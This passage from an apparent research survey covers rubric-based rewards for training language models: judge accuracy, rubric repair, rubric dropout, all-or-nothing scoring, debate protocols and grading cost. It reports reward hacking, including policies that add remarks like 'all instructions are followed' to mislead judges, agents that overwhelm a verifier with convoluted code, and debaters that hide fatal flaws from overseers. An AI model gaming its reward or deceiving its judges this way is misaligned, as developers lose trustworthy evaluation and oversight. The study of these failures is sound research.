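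The researchers added a negative question of the kind missing from the 4:45 clock list. They ask a vision-language model whether the picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and the reward is the probability that it answers "No". They tuned the question's wording on about 200 images. On 202 human-labelled pairs of pictures, the new check scored the clean picture higher 80 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the preference score and 58 percent for the object detector, counting ties as half.

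Adding the check to the object detector raised realism from 0.410 to 0.555 on WISE, an image benchmark, and the overall score from 0.329 to 0.382. Adding it to the preference score also raised realism, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.612 to 0.547. Part of that drop may come from losing the oversaturated colour that the preference score encourages. The new check also scored the flawed picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so a model trained for longer could well learn to exploit it too.

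Ordinary code can do more of the checking when the work being judged is an AI agent's actions. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated smartphone, with tasks such as updating contacts or booking a cab. Its verifier examines every action that changes something. It requires exact matches for items such as identification numbers, uses a language model with a rubric for free text, and adds checks against attempts to hack that model. It also checks whether the actions happened in a valid order and on time.

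On 450 runs labelled by people, this verifier agreed with the human labels 98 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a language-model judge alone. Its precision was 99 percent, compared with 53 percent for the judge alone, so nearly half of the runs the judge accepted were failures. The two systems differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much the checks against hacking contributed. Most of the gain may well come from the exact matching.

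### Repairing the list before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find gaps in a rubric before a policy exploits them. An attacker model writes an answer that should satisfy the whole rubric despite a serious defect. If the judge gives it full marks, a separate quality judge decides whether the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse. If so, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

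For example, an answer may correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a criterion for the continent.

The researchers measured rubric quality by how often the rubric ranked the better of two answers higher, with GPT-4.1-mini grading each criterion. Rubrics written in one step averaged 70.1 percent over nine test sets, the best competing method 74.0 percent, and RubricArmor 77.1 percent. Rubrics built with sample answers that were not written to exploit them scored 72.8 percent, so the deliberate attacks contributed to the gain. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

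A set of criteria can rank ordinary answers correctly and still fail against a policy that looks for gaps. The fool rate of Roy and colleagues comes closer to testing for this. They used failed criteria to propose edits, such as capping the score, naming what not to reward, or splitting a criterion into smaller ones, and kept an edit only if it lowered the fool rate without making judges disagree much more. The rate fell from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, so more than a third of the attacks still worked. Some of the edits also turn a simple criterion into a compound one, which judges find harder to apply.

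### Changing the list during training

A policy trained on a fixed list of criteria has the same target throughout training. Yang and colleagues, whose study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to track a policy trained against GPT-4o-mini, propose Rubric Dropout to change this. At each training step, it removes a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three, and scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria. A stock opening that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing when that criterion is removed.

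The table gives Claude's scores for Qwen3-8B in percent. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30 percent | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50 percent | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline without stopping it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. This is probably because hiding criteria at random barely changes the average reward for each behaviour, and mainly adds noise to the reward for behaviour that depends on a single criterion. Dropout also can't reward a quality that was never on the list. Claude also used rubrics to grade the answers, so the scores wouldn't reflect damage to qualities that those rubrics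 omit.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test the same thing and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5 percent of the time. The researchers therefore tried hiding similar criteria as a block, which improved Claude's scores further at the same dropout rate.

Rewriting the list during training can add missing sub-questions. Qin and colleagues cite EvoRubrics, DynamicRubric and ARCO as methods that adapt the rubric or the judge while the policy learns. This has an advantage over attacks staged before training, because the policy's answers show which gaps it is exploiting.

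In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an updated reward can work if it lists the attributes where a little more of the shared resource would currently raise utility the most. If the optimiser also wastes nothing, a small enough increase in this reward raises utility.

In the 300-word example, suppose the policy now spends 180 words on the diagnosis and 60 on each of the other two parts. If the rubric listed only the treatment and the exceptions, the policy would shift words to them, and quality would rise from 28.9 to 30.0 by the time all three parts reached 100 words. If the rubric then stayed the same, the diagnosis would shrink to nothing and quality would fall to 24.5. Whoever rewrites the rubric therefore has to keep pace with the policy and notice what its answers have started to lack. In the model, if the optimiser may waste resources, no strategy is guaranteed to do better than switching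 it off at once.

### An overall rating beside the list

A developer can also keep the list and add one overall rating, much as Sparrow's developers combined rule scores with a score for general preference. A judge that rates the whole answer may detect faults that the list omits. For example, all the baseline methods that Pham and colleagues tested raised the faithfulness reward, but two language-model judges that compared whole answers preferred none of the resulting policies to the untrained model. Judges without a rubric also flagged problems with the medical policies whose rubric scores had improved.

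However, the rating brings back the broad question that decomposition was meant to avoid, and when Viswanathan and colleagues trained a policy on such ratings alone, it got worse. If the developer adds a rating to the list's score, anything that wrongly raises the rating works like the planted bonus in CHERRL.

How the two scores are combined makes a difference. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | List | Overall rating | Average | Product |
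|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre but honest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Padded to cover the list | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Fools the overall rating | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Averaging the two scores gives first place to the answer that exploits the rating, while multiplying them gives it to the honest answer. With multiplication, a trick has to inflate both scores to get the full benefit. Some tricks will, especially if the same model produces both scores.

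It seems safer to keep the overall rating out of the reward. RubricArmor uses its broad question about quality only while repairing the rubric, before the policy starts training. A developer can also use the question at regular checkpoints, preferably with a different model as the judge, and stop training when the rating falls. The developer is then using the rating to choose among a few dozen versions of the policy instead of to shape every update, so the policy has little opportunity to learn what fools the judge.

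## What happens as the number of conditions grows

The 4:45 clock needed three questions, but a rubric for a medical answer can have thirty criteria. A developer can combine the criteria into one question, list them separately in a single call to the judge, or ask about each in its own call. Adding more criteria causes different problems in each case.

### Many conditions in one question

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, when judges wrongly gave credit for a compound criterion that was only partly met, the answer had usually met one required condition but not another. Incomplete lists, such as three items where the criterion asked for five, made up only about 3 percent of all wrong credits.

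It is unknown how quickly accuracy falls as the number of conditions grows from two to, say, six. Sabour and colleagues found that their long question was brittle once it had four or more conditions, but they gave no error rates. Rao and Callison-Burch found no consistent relation between the length of a criterion and their classifier's accuracy on it. That is a weak test, because they had few criteria per dataset and a long criterion can still contain only one condition.

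### Many criteria in one call

When a judge grades several criteria in one call, its verdict on one can depend on which others are on the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this by having the same judge grade the same answers with all criteria in one call and with each criterion in a separate call. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B gave the same verdicts both ways, in percent. The last column shows the rate expected if each verdict changed independently, calculated by raising the single-criterion rate to the power of the number of criteria.

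| Benchmark | Criteria | Same verdict on one criterion | Same verdict on all | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (yes/no) | 2 | 89.5 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| HealthBench (yes/no) | 4 | 88.2 | 60.0 | 60.5 |
| HealthBench (yes/no) | 8 | 88.4 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| ResearchQA (0 to 4) | 2 | 83.7 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| ResearchQA (0 to 4) | 4 | 75.6 | 40.5 | 32.7 |
| ResearchQA (0 to 4) | 8 | 76.0 | 21.6 | 11.1 |

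Random variation explains little of this, since repeated runs of the same set-up agreed on at least 98 percent of verdicts. Reordering the list or adding criteria from unrelated conversations also changed verdicts. Adding a criterion to a rubric may therefore change the verdicts on the existing ones.

Inconsistent verdicts are not necessarily less accurate. Grading all the criteria in one call seems to change which ones a judge gets wrong more than how many. Qwen3-32B agreed with the reference, GPT-4.1, on 83.0 percent of HealthBench criteria in separate calls and 81.5 percent in one call. The smaller Qwen3-8B agreed more often in one call (77.3 percent) than in separate calls (72.9 percent). The medical experts in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also agreed with judges about equally often whether the criteria were graded separately or together.

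Training a judge to reproduce its own separate-call verdicts makes it more consistent. On ResearchQA, the share of answers on which Qwen3-8B gave identical verdicts in one call and in separate calls rose from 22 to 59 percent. But on HealthBench, the same training lowered its one-call agreement with GPT-4.1 from 77.3 to 73.1 percent.

### How errors add up over a list

Separate calls stop criteria from influencing each other, but every extra criterion is another chance for a mistake. If the judge wrongly denies a met criterion with probability e, and its errors are independent, a good output passes all n criteria with probability

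(1 − e)ⁿ.

The table assumes an error rate of 5 percent. Its last two columns assume that the score is an equal-weight average of the criteria. They show how much the score drops when an output fails one criterion, and the standard deviation that the judge's errors add to it.

| Criteria | Good outputs rejected by an all-or-nothing rule | Loss from one failed criterion | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
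| 3 | 14% | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 79% | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Suppose an output must meet every criterion and the judge's errors are independent. To accept 90 percent of good outputs, the judge can wrongly deny at most 3.5 percent of met criteria on a list of three, 1 percent on a list of ten and 0.35 percent on a list of thirty. The judge rejects fewer good outputs if its errors tend to fall on the same ones. If the errors always coincide, a judge that wrongly denies 5 percent of met criteria rejects 5 percent of good outputs, however long the list is.

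In return, the all-or-nothing rule accepts fewer bad outputs. As conditions are added, the acceptance rate for outputs that fail every criterion falls quickly towards a minimum set by errors that the questions share. Outputs that fail only one criterion are harder to exclude. If the judge wrongly credits an unmet criterion 10 percent of the time, such an output passes a list of ten criteria 6.3 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a good output. With thirty criteria, the figures are 2.3 and 21 percent. The good output is 9.5 times as likely to pass in both cases, so the longer list rejects more good outputs without getting better at distinguishing them from outputs that fail one criterion.

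A developer could allow for the judge's mistakes by accepting any output that passes 27 of 30 criteria. This rule would accept 94 percent of good outputs, but also 82 percent of outputs that fail the most important criterion and meet the other 29, even if the judge always spots that failure.

Published agreement rates suggest that a 5 percent error rate is realistic for a good judge. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, wrongly denied 3.2 percent of all medical criteria, which would be 6.4 percent of the met ones if the answers met half of them. Its verdicts matched the frontier panel's 92.1 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent for GPT-4o-mini. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten verdicts on an answer match the panel's is

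0.921¹⁰ = 44 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.829¹⁰ = 15 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

With thirty criteria, the chances that a complete grading is right are 8 percent and less than half a percent. These are rough estimates, because real errors may cluster on difficult answers, as the verdict changes did on ResearchQA. Still, 92 percent agreement on individual criteria does not imply that most complete gradings are right.

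### One essential condition among thirty

Averaging the criteria makes the score much less sensitive to the judge's mistakes, but also less sensitive to the policy's. With 20 equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails the one essential condition loses only 5 percent of the maximum score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* objects to treating triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, as one criterion among thirty. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on a weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. The policy trained on grouped criteria wrote 5,300 characters and met both.

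As the number of conditions n grows, the loss from failing one condition shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the noise from the judge's random mistakes shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With a 5 percent error rate, the loss and the noise are about equal at 20 conditions. On longer lists, the judge's mistakes typically move the average score more than the missing referral does.

Dilution works a little differently under GRPO because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers. If all eight answers in a group meet the other 19 criteria, the essential one decides the whole reward, however small its weight. Dilution occurs when the answers also differ on other criteria. An answer that omits the referral gets the higher reward if it meets two more minor criteria than the other answers, and a longer list usually has more minor criteria to meet.

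The number of criteria on a list can therefore overstate how many affect training. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training AI agents on long tasks, started from a list of 21 criteria. The untrained policy failed "Protects secret values" 81.8 percent of the time and "Uses allowed tools only" 2.8 percent of the time. At those rates, answers in a group of eight would differ on the secrets criterion about 80 percent of the time and on the tools criterion about 20 percent of the time. *DRACO* excludes criteria that nearly every answer passes from the reward.

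An all-or-nothing rule prevents an answer from making up for the missing referral, but on a long list it can weaken the incentive to include one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives this effect for the case where the policy meets each criterion independently of the others. Raising one criterion's pass rate by a percentage point then raises the expected reward by one percentage point times the product of the other criteria's pass rates. If there are ten others and each passes 80 percent of the time, the gain is about 0.11 percentage points.

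| Criteria | Gain per point, average | Gain per point, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.014 |

The strict rule gives the stronger incentive on the two shorter lists but a much weaker one on the list of 20. With a better policy, one that passes the other criteria 95 percent of the time, the strict rule still gives the stronger incentive at 20. The weaker result on the long list is a reason to apply the strict rule to small groups of criteria, as ProRubric does with its two to five groups per rubric.

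### Experiments with longer lists

Longer lists can make judges more accurate on ordinary outputs. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) had a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters predict which of two generated images people preferred, using 1, 5, 10 or 20 machine-written rubrics per item. Accuracy rose from 69.8 percent to 70.2, 72.1 and 74.4 percent. Nobody had optimised the images against the judge, so the result doesn't show whether longer lists help it resist hacking.

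Training results are less clear-cut. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rubrics of four sizes and tested it on three search benchmarks and three sets of difficult questions.

| Constraints per rubric | ResearchQA | DRBench | LocalSearch | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 70.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 57.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
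| 15–25 | 62.2 | 37.3 | 36.7 | 52.0 | 74.0 | 80.8 |
| 25–30 | 70.3 | 41.7 | 36.3 | 55.5 | 71.3 | 83.0 |
| 40–50 | 71.9 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 54.0 | 73.3 | 79.8 |

The paper concludes that reasoning tasks favour short rubrics and that search tasks improve consistently with longer ones. The results support the claim about reasoning, since the shortest rubrics did best on all three question sets. The claim about search is too strong, because going from 5–8 constraints to 15–25 lowered the ResearchQA score by 8 points, and the longest rubrics beat the shortest by less than 3 points on every search benchmark.

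Extra criteria can also cancel each other out. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from a baseline method that keeps adding criteria during training. When training returned to the same video clip, the model that writes the criteria copied two existing ones word for word and gave the copies the opposite sign. A criterion worth +1 and its copy worth −1 add up to zero for every answer, so GRPO can no longer learn anything from the pair. The model had only 9 billion parameters, and a stronger one might avoid such an obvious conflict, but any method that automatically adds criteria needs a check for duplicates and contradictions.

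### Strict rewards for many instructions

How often a strict rule gives a reward also depends on how often the policy meets each condition. *SWE-IF* (2025), a test of instruction following in programming, found that when tasks had three or more instructions, most of the advanced models of the time met all of them in fewer than half of the tasks. Even the best stayed below 90 percent on a single instruction. A policy that meets each of ten instructions 90 percent of the time, independently, meets all ten 35 percent of the time. If a judge checks each instruction separately and wrongly fails 5 percent of those that were met, also independently, 21 percent of answers are both correct and rewarded.

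He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, compared strict and lenient rewards directly. They trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, using a judge fine-tuned on human verdicts. One reward was all-or-nothing, another was the share of criteria met, and a hybrid averaged the two. The table gives the percentage of test answers that met every criterion.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
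|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

The paper reports the hybrid's average as 55.7, but the hybrid's three category scores average 52.8. The hybrid therefore ranks last of the three rewards, whereas the paper places it second.

The all-or-nothing reward had an advantage here because the benchmark also counts only answers that meet every criterion. It still lost by 8 points on instructions from earlier turns. The test prompts average 6 to 10 criteria, and the untrained model already met them all about half the time. If the training prompts were similar, most groups would have contained both successes and failures, which GRPO needs. The all-or-nothing reward could easily fail with thirty criteria or a weaker policy.

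### Hacking and the length of the list

No study seems to have measured how reward hacking changes with the number of criteria. The closest candidate is *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026), in which Yoon, Seo and colleagues trained five model configurations on requests with one to five added constraints, such as including exactly five numbers. Programs checked the constraints, and the reward was the share satisfied.

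On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0 to 44.9 percent, while response quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. The programs left little room for a judge's misreadings, so the main problem was coverage, as no program checked whether the response answered the request. Even without this training, a model can meet a constraint and fail to answer the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request well when given only that request, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it returned little more than "0 1 2 3 4" and passed.

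Yoon and colleagues broke down their results by type of constraint but not by number of constraints, although their training data would have allowed it. Quality fell most on word-level constraints, which were the hardest for the untrained models. Their remedy adds a bonus when the response is about as probable, given the request alone, as the original model's answers. This kept quality at 4.6 but cut the gain in constraint satisfaction by more than half, to 34.6 percent.

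In two other projects, a hack disappeared after the developers added criteria to the list. The policy trained by He and colleagues had learned to mislead the judge by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed". They added two criteria to every prompt, one against such remarks and one against answers that break off mid-sentence, and the behaviour stopped. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent against an early version of the Gaia2 verifier, it learned to fill its actions with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the judge and produced false positives. Adding one general style check stopped this. Both reports are qualitative, and in both cases the new criteria targeted a hack that the developers had already seen, so neither shows what adding ten unrelated criteria would do.

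It is also unclear in theory whether adding conditions reduces reward hacking, since a longer list can cover what a shorter one misses but also gives each condition less weight. A clean test would train the same policy on random subsets of 3, 10 and 30 criteria from one long rubric, then measure quality without using the rubric. Rubric Dropout came close by hiding up to half the criteria at each step, but over a whole run its policies still trained on the full list.

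### Flaws hidden in long arguments

A long argument is an extreme case of a list of conditions, because its conclusion may depend on every step and there may be too many steps for the judge to check. Length alone doesn't always make a judge less accurate. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the outputs in six datasets by length and found that accuracy generally fell with length in only three of them, though none of the outputs were written to hide a mistake.

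In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happens when someone tries to hide a mistake. They were testing debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their judges. Two debaters defend opposite answers, break their arguments into smaller claims, and keep narrowing a disputed claim until it is simple enough for a human to judge. They hoped the honest debater would always steer the debate towards the other side's mistake.

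In trials where people debated physics questions, the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. To do this, a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such sub-claims are all true is less than 0.1 percent, yet each one looks plausible on its own.

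Their simplest illustration uses a number too large to factor. The honest debater can use a primality test to show that it has factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors lie. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different, but they found no such telltale difference in the physics debates.

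Spot checks are little help. If one step in thirty is wrong and the judge checks three at random, the judge finds the error 10 percent of the time. Being suspicious of long arguments that depend on every step doesn't help much either, because honest arguments can have the same form. In Barnes and Christiano's partly expanded honest examples, which already had 20 to 30 steps, the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident in a single step to favour the honest side. Thirty independent steps at 99 percent give only 74 percent confidence in the conclusion. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws.

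### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds a protocol around the robust kind. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim until it reaches a human judgement. If the prover is right about the direction of the error, it earns a reward proportional to the error's size.

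Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever sub-claim the prover picks is probably true, and the estimate for it was then only 0.1 too low, so the prover gains little. If the prover hides the flaw again one level down, the error shrinks to about 0.01. A dishonest prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that nobody can find.

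The same caution can make an honest prover lose if their argument fails whenever any single step does. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for honest provers whose arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion needs all of its q sub-claims, ρ equals q, because in the worst case the errors never coincide and their probabilities add up. When each sub-claim is 5 percent doubtful, the majority claim is at most 20 percent doubtful. In the worst case, a conclusion that needs all of ten sub-claims is 50 percent doubtful, and one that needs all of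 twenty is certain to fail.

If an argument is unstable, the estimator can still keep a dishonest prover from winning on average, but the protocol may reject a correct answer. The honest prover must also be able to answer every sub-claim that might come up. The guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/ρ^(d+1) for a debate with d levels of splitting. With two levels, that is 1/64 for ρ = 4 and 1/1,000 for ρ = 10, so even small errors in the reward could outweigh the incentive to be honest.

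The number of sub-claims per level must also stay small, because the proof's bound on the estimator's computation grows exponentially with that number. The result is a theorem rather than an experimental finding. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

The closest a rubric can come to a stable argument is to ask several questions about the same essential condition and accept the majority answer, rather than rely on one verdict. This helps only to the extent that the judge's errors on those questions differ.

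## What the extra model calls cost

Asking the judge more questions takes more calls, and training repeats those calls at every step. Their number is

calls = prompts × sampled answers × criteria × judge samples,

where judge samples is how many times the judge answers each question. A GRPO step with 256 prompts and 8 answers each takes 2,048 calls under single-score judging. Ten separately graded criteria raise that to 20,480, and averaging five verdicts per criterion raises it to 102,400. One-call grading needs only 2,048, because the judge handles the whole list at once.

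Making ten times as many calls does not necessarily cost ten times as much, because model providers charge by the token. They charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

### Reading the same answer ten times

Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and each of ten criteria has 50. The table leaves out the prompt and the judge's instructions.

| Arrangement | Tokens read per answer | Tokens read per training step |
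|---|---|---|
| One question | 1,050 | 2.2 million |
| Ten criteria in one call | 1,500 | 3.1 million |
| Ten separate calls | 10,500 | 21.5 million |
| Ten separate calls with caching, in full-price tokens | 2,400 | 4.9 million |

The last row assumes prompt caching. When several requests begin with the same text, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text and charge less for it. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. The provider then charges full price for the answer in the first call and a tenth of that in each of the other nine, which removes 90 percent of the cost gap between separate calls and one call.

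Caching reduces the cost of rereading the answer being graded only if the answer comes before the criterion in the request. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of Jev with language-model judges, the criterion came first, so almost all of Luna's separate calls could reuse only the fixed instructions and were billed at full price for the answer. Sending all ten calls at once can also prevent reuse, because the first call has to store the answer before the others can read it from the cache.

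### What caching doesn't save

When Luna judged with separate calls, it wrote about 173 tokens per verdict, including its reasoning, and each token cost six times as much as an uncached input token. Ten verdicts come to about 1,730 tokens, which is more than the policy wrote, and cost as much as about 10,380 uncached input tokens. Caching doesn't reduce this cost.

One-call grading reduces the token count somewhat, to about 114 per verdict for Luna. Counting both reading and writing, the ten separate calls in the example cost about 2.5 times as much as a single call if nothing is cached, and 1.5 times as much with caching.

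Rao and Callison-Burch had three language models give 5,003 verdicts on nine sets of texts with human labels. Grading in separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests as grading in one call, but cost only 1.82 times as much with Luna, 1.79 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.23 times with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The DeepSeek figure depends partly on which companies happened to host the model each time, and at list prices it would have been 1.56.

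Running calls in parallel saves time but not money, and a training step must still wait for its slowest grading. When DeepSeek graded essays by English learners with the whole rubric in one call, a tenth of the gradings took more than two minutes. Providers also limit the rate of requests. At 10 requests per second, 2,048 calls take about three and a half minutes, and 20,480 calls take about 34 minutes.

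A judge that returns only the probability of "Yes" generates almost no text, but gradient-guided image search also needs backward passes through the judge. Sabour and colleagues use the reward's gradient at every step of the search. For each question, the judge processes the predicted picture in a forward pass, and a backward pass then computes how each pixel affects its answer. The backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. With three questions and 50 steps, the search needs 150 passes in each direction, whereas best-of-N needs three forward passes per finished picture. The search can add up the three gradients before passing them back through the image generator, so the extra questions don't multiply that part of the work. It also needs access to the judge's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

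### Four days of grading for three hours of training

Viswanathan and colleagues graded two answers to each of 130,000 instructions, with 25 scores per checklist item for each answer. The total was therefore 6.5 million scores multiplied by the average number of items on a checklist. The grading took about four days on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, and training a policy on the results took about three hours on the same kind of machine.

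They also tried fewer scores per item.

| Scores per item | Hours of grading |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 25 | 92 |

Cutting the number of scores per item from 25 to 3 saved only about two thirds of the time, probably because the judge has to read each answer and item once no matter how many scores it gives. Results on IFEval and InFoBench were about the same with any number of scores. On FollowBench, the gains were less consistent with fewer than 25, especially for constraints on content. Five scores per item kept most of the benefit and took less than half the time.

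If the software gives access to the judge's token probabilities, repeated scoring may be largely unnecessary. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, computed the average score from the probabilities that Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned to each possible rating. They tested this on pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, one successful and one failed. A single evaluation scored this way ranked the successful attempt higher 74.7 percent of the time, about as often as the average of 16 ordinary ratings did. Single ordinary ratings tied in 27 percent of pairs, whereas the probability-based scores never tied.

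### Do criteria read together affect each other?

The saving from one-call grading is worthwhile only if the verdicts remain as good. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two arrangements and repeated some of the one-call requests unchanged to see how often verdicts change by chance.

| Judge | Cost per 1,000 verdicts, separate calls | Cost per 1,000 verdicts, one call | Verdicts that differ between the two | Verdicts that change on repetition |
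|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.37 | $0.20 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $4.11 | $2.30 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.84 | $0.68 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

So about half of the changed verdicts would have changed anyway. The rest may come from reading the criteria together, but the two sets of runs were eight days apart, and the providers could have updated the models in between.

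The changes had little effect on accuracy. Of 27 comparisons (three judges on nine datasets), 16 showed no difference larger than five points, 7 were unclear and 4 were significant. Luna and Gemini each gained about six points on the learners' essays when they read the whole rubric. Luna lost 5.3 points on long answers to questions, and Gemini lost 4.5 on chatbot replies.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* also found many changed verdicts but no consistent loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite a warning that every added criterion creates new ways for criteria to interfere with each other. This fits the lower consistency on longer lists but provides little evidence about accuracy.

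Human graders are also prone to halo, where scores on separate traits move together. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared models with two human raters on two essay sets, using the same marking scheme. On each set, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater.

There isn't much reason to make a separate call for each sub-question when judging ordinary answers. Separate calls might matter more during training, since a persuasive passage could influence a dozen verdicts at once if the judge gives them together. But nobody seems to have trained the same policy both ways to compare.

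Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives one rating for the whole rubric, takes even less compute. In the example above, the judge reads 1,500 tokens and only has to write a number. But without separate verdicts, the developer can't apply a veto or an all-or-nothing rule.

### Judges that write nothing

Rao and Callison-Burch tested two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which they call decision models. Each reads an answer and all its criteria in one request. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and the Decider costs $0.02. Output is free for both.

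All 5,003 verdicts cost six cents with Jev. With separate calls, Luna cost 29 times as much, DeepSeek 66 times and Gemini 325 times. Jev finished in 29 seconds, while the language models took between 14 minutes and an hour and 45 minutes. At these rates, the 20,480 verdicts of one training step would cost $0.26 with Jev, $7.55 with Luna and $84 with Gemini. Over 300 steps, the total would be $78 with Jev, about $2,300 with Luna and about $25,000 with Gemini.

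Jev was significantly more accurate than a language model in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 4. The Decider was ahead in 8 and behind in 5. But matching these language models does not always mean being accurate. On the chatbot replies, giving every reply the same rating would have been right 60 percent of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three language models.

The low price is well established, but resistance to hacking isn't, because Rao and Callison-Burch did not train a policy against either decision model or test whether the questions in one request influence each other.

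Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies against a very cheap judge. They left a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer meets a criterion. The probe they used as a judge in training learned from 3,766 verdicts by GPT-4o, which cost $2.43. In a separate test on fixed science answers, a probe of the same design, trained on more verdicts, scored 0.835 on macro-F1, while the same Qwen3 model scored 0.443 when it had to write its verdicts. The model's activations evidently contained much of the information needed to judge the answers, but its written verdicts didn't reliably reflect it.

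They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, once with the probe and once with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts.

| | Probe, 1.7 billion | Written verdicts, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Total judging time | 2.3 hours | 25.0 hours |
| Total training time | 8.9 hours | 11.2 hours |
| Final rubric score (0.232 before training) | 0.643 | 0.594 |

Judging time differed by a factor of almost 11, but the whole run was only a fifth shorter because the judge calls ran in parallel and most of the time went to generating answers and updating the policy. A team that pays for each call would notice the difference much more than one with its own hardware.

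The difference in final scores favours the probe more than it should. GPT-4o both graded the final policies and supplied the probe's training labels, so the probe learned to imitate the grader, including its errors. Some of the improvement is real, since human raters preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 blind comparisons, and the probe-trained policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 33.5 to 38.8 percent. However, the raters were members of the research team, and they did not compare the two trained policies.

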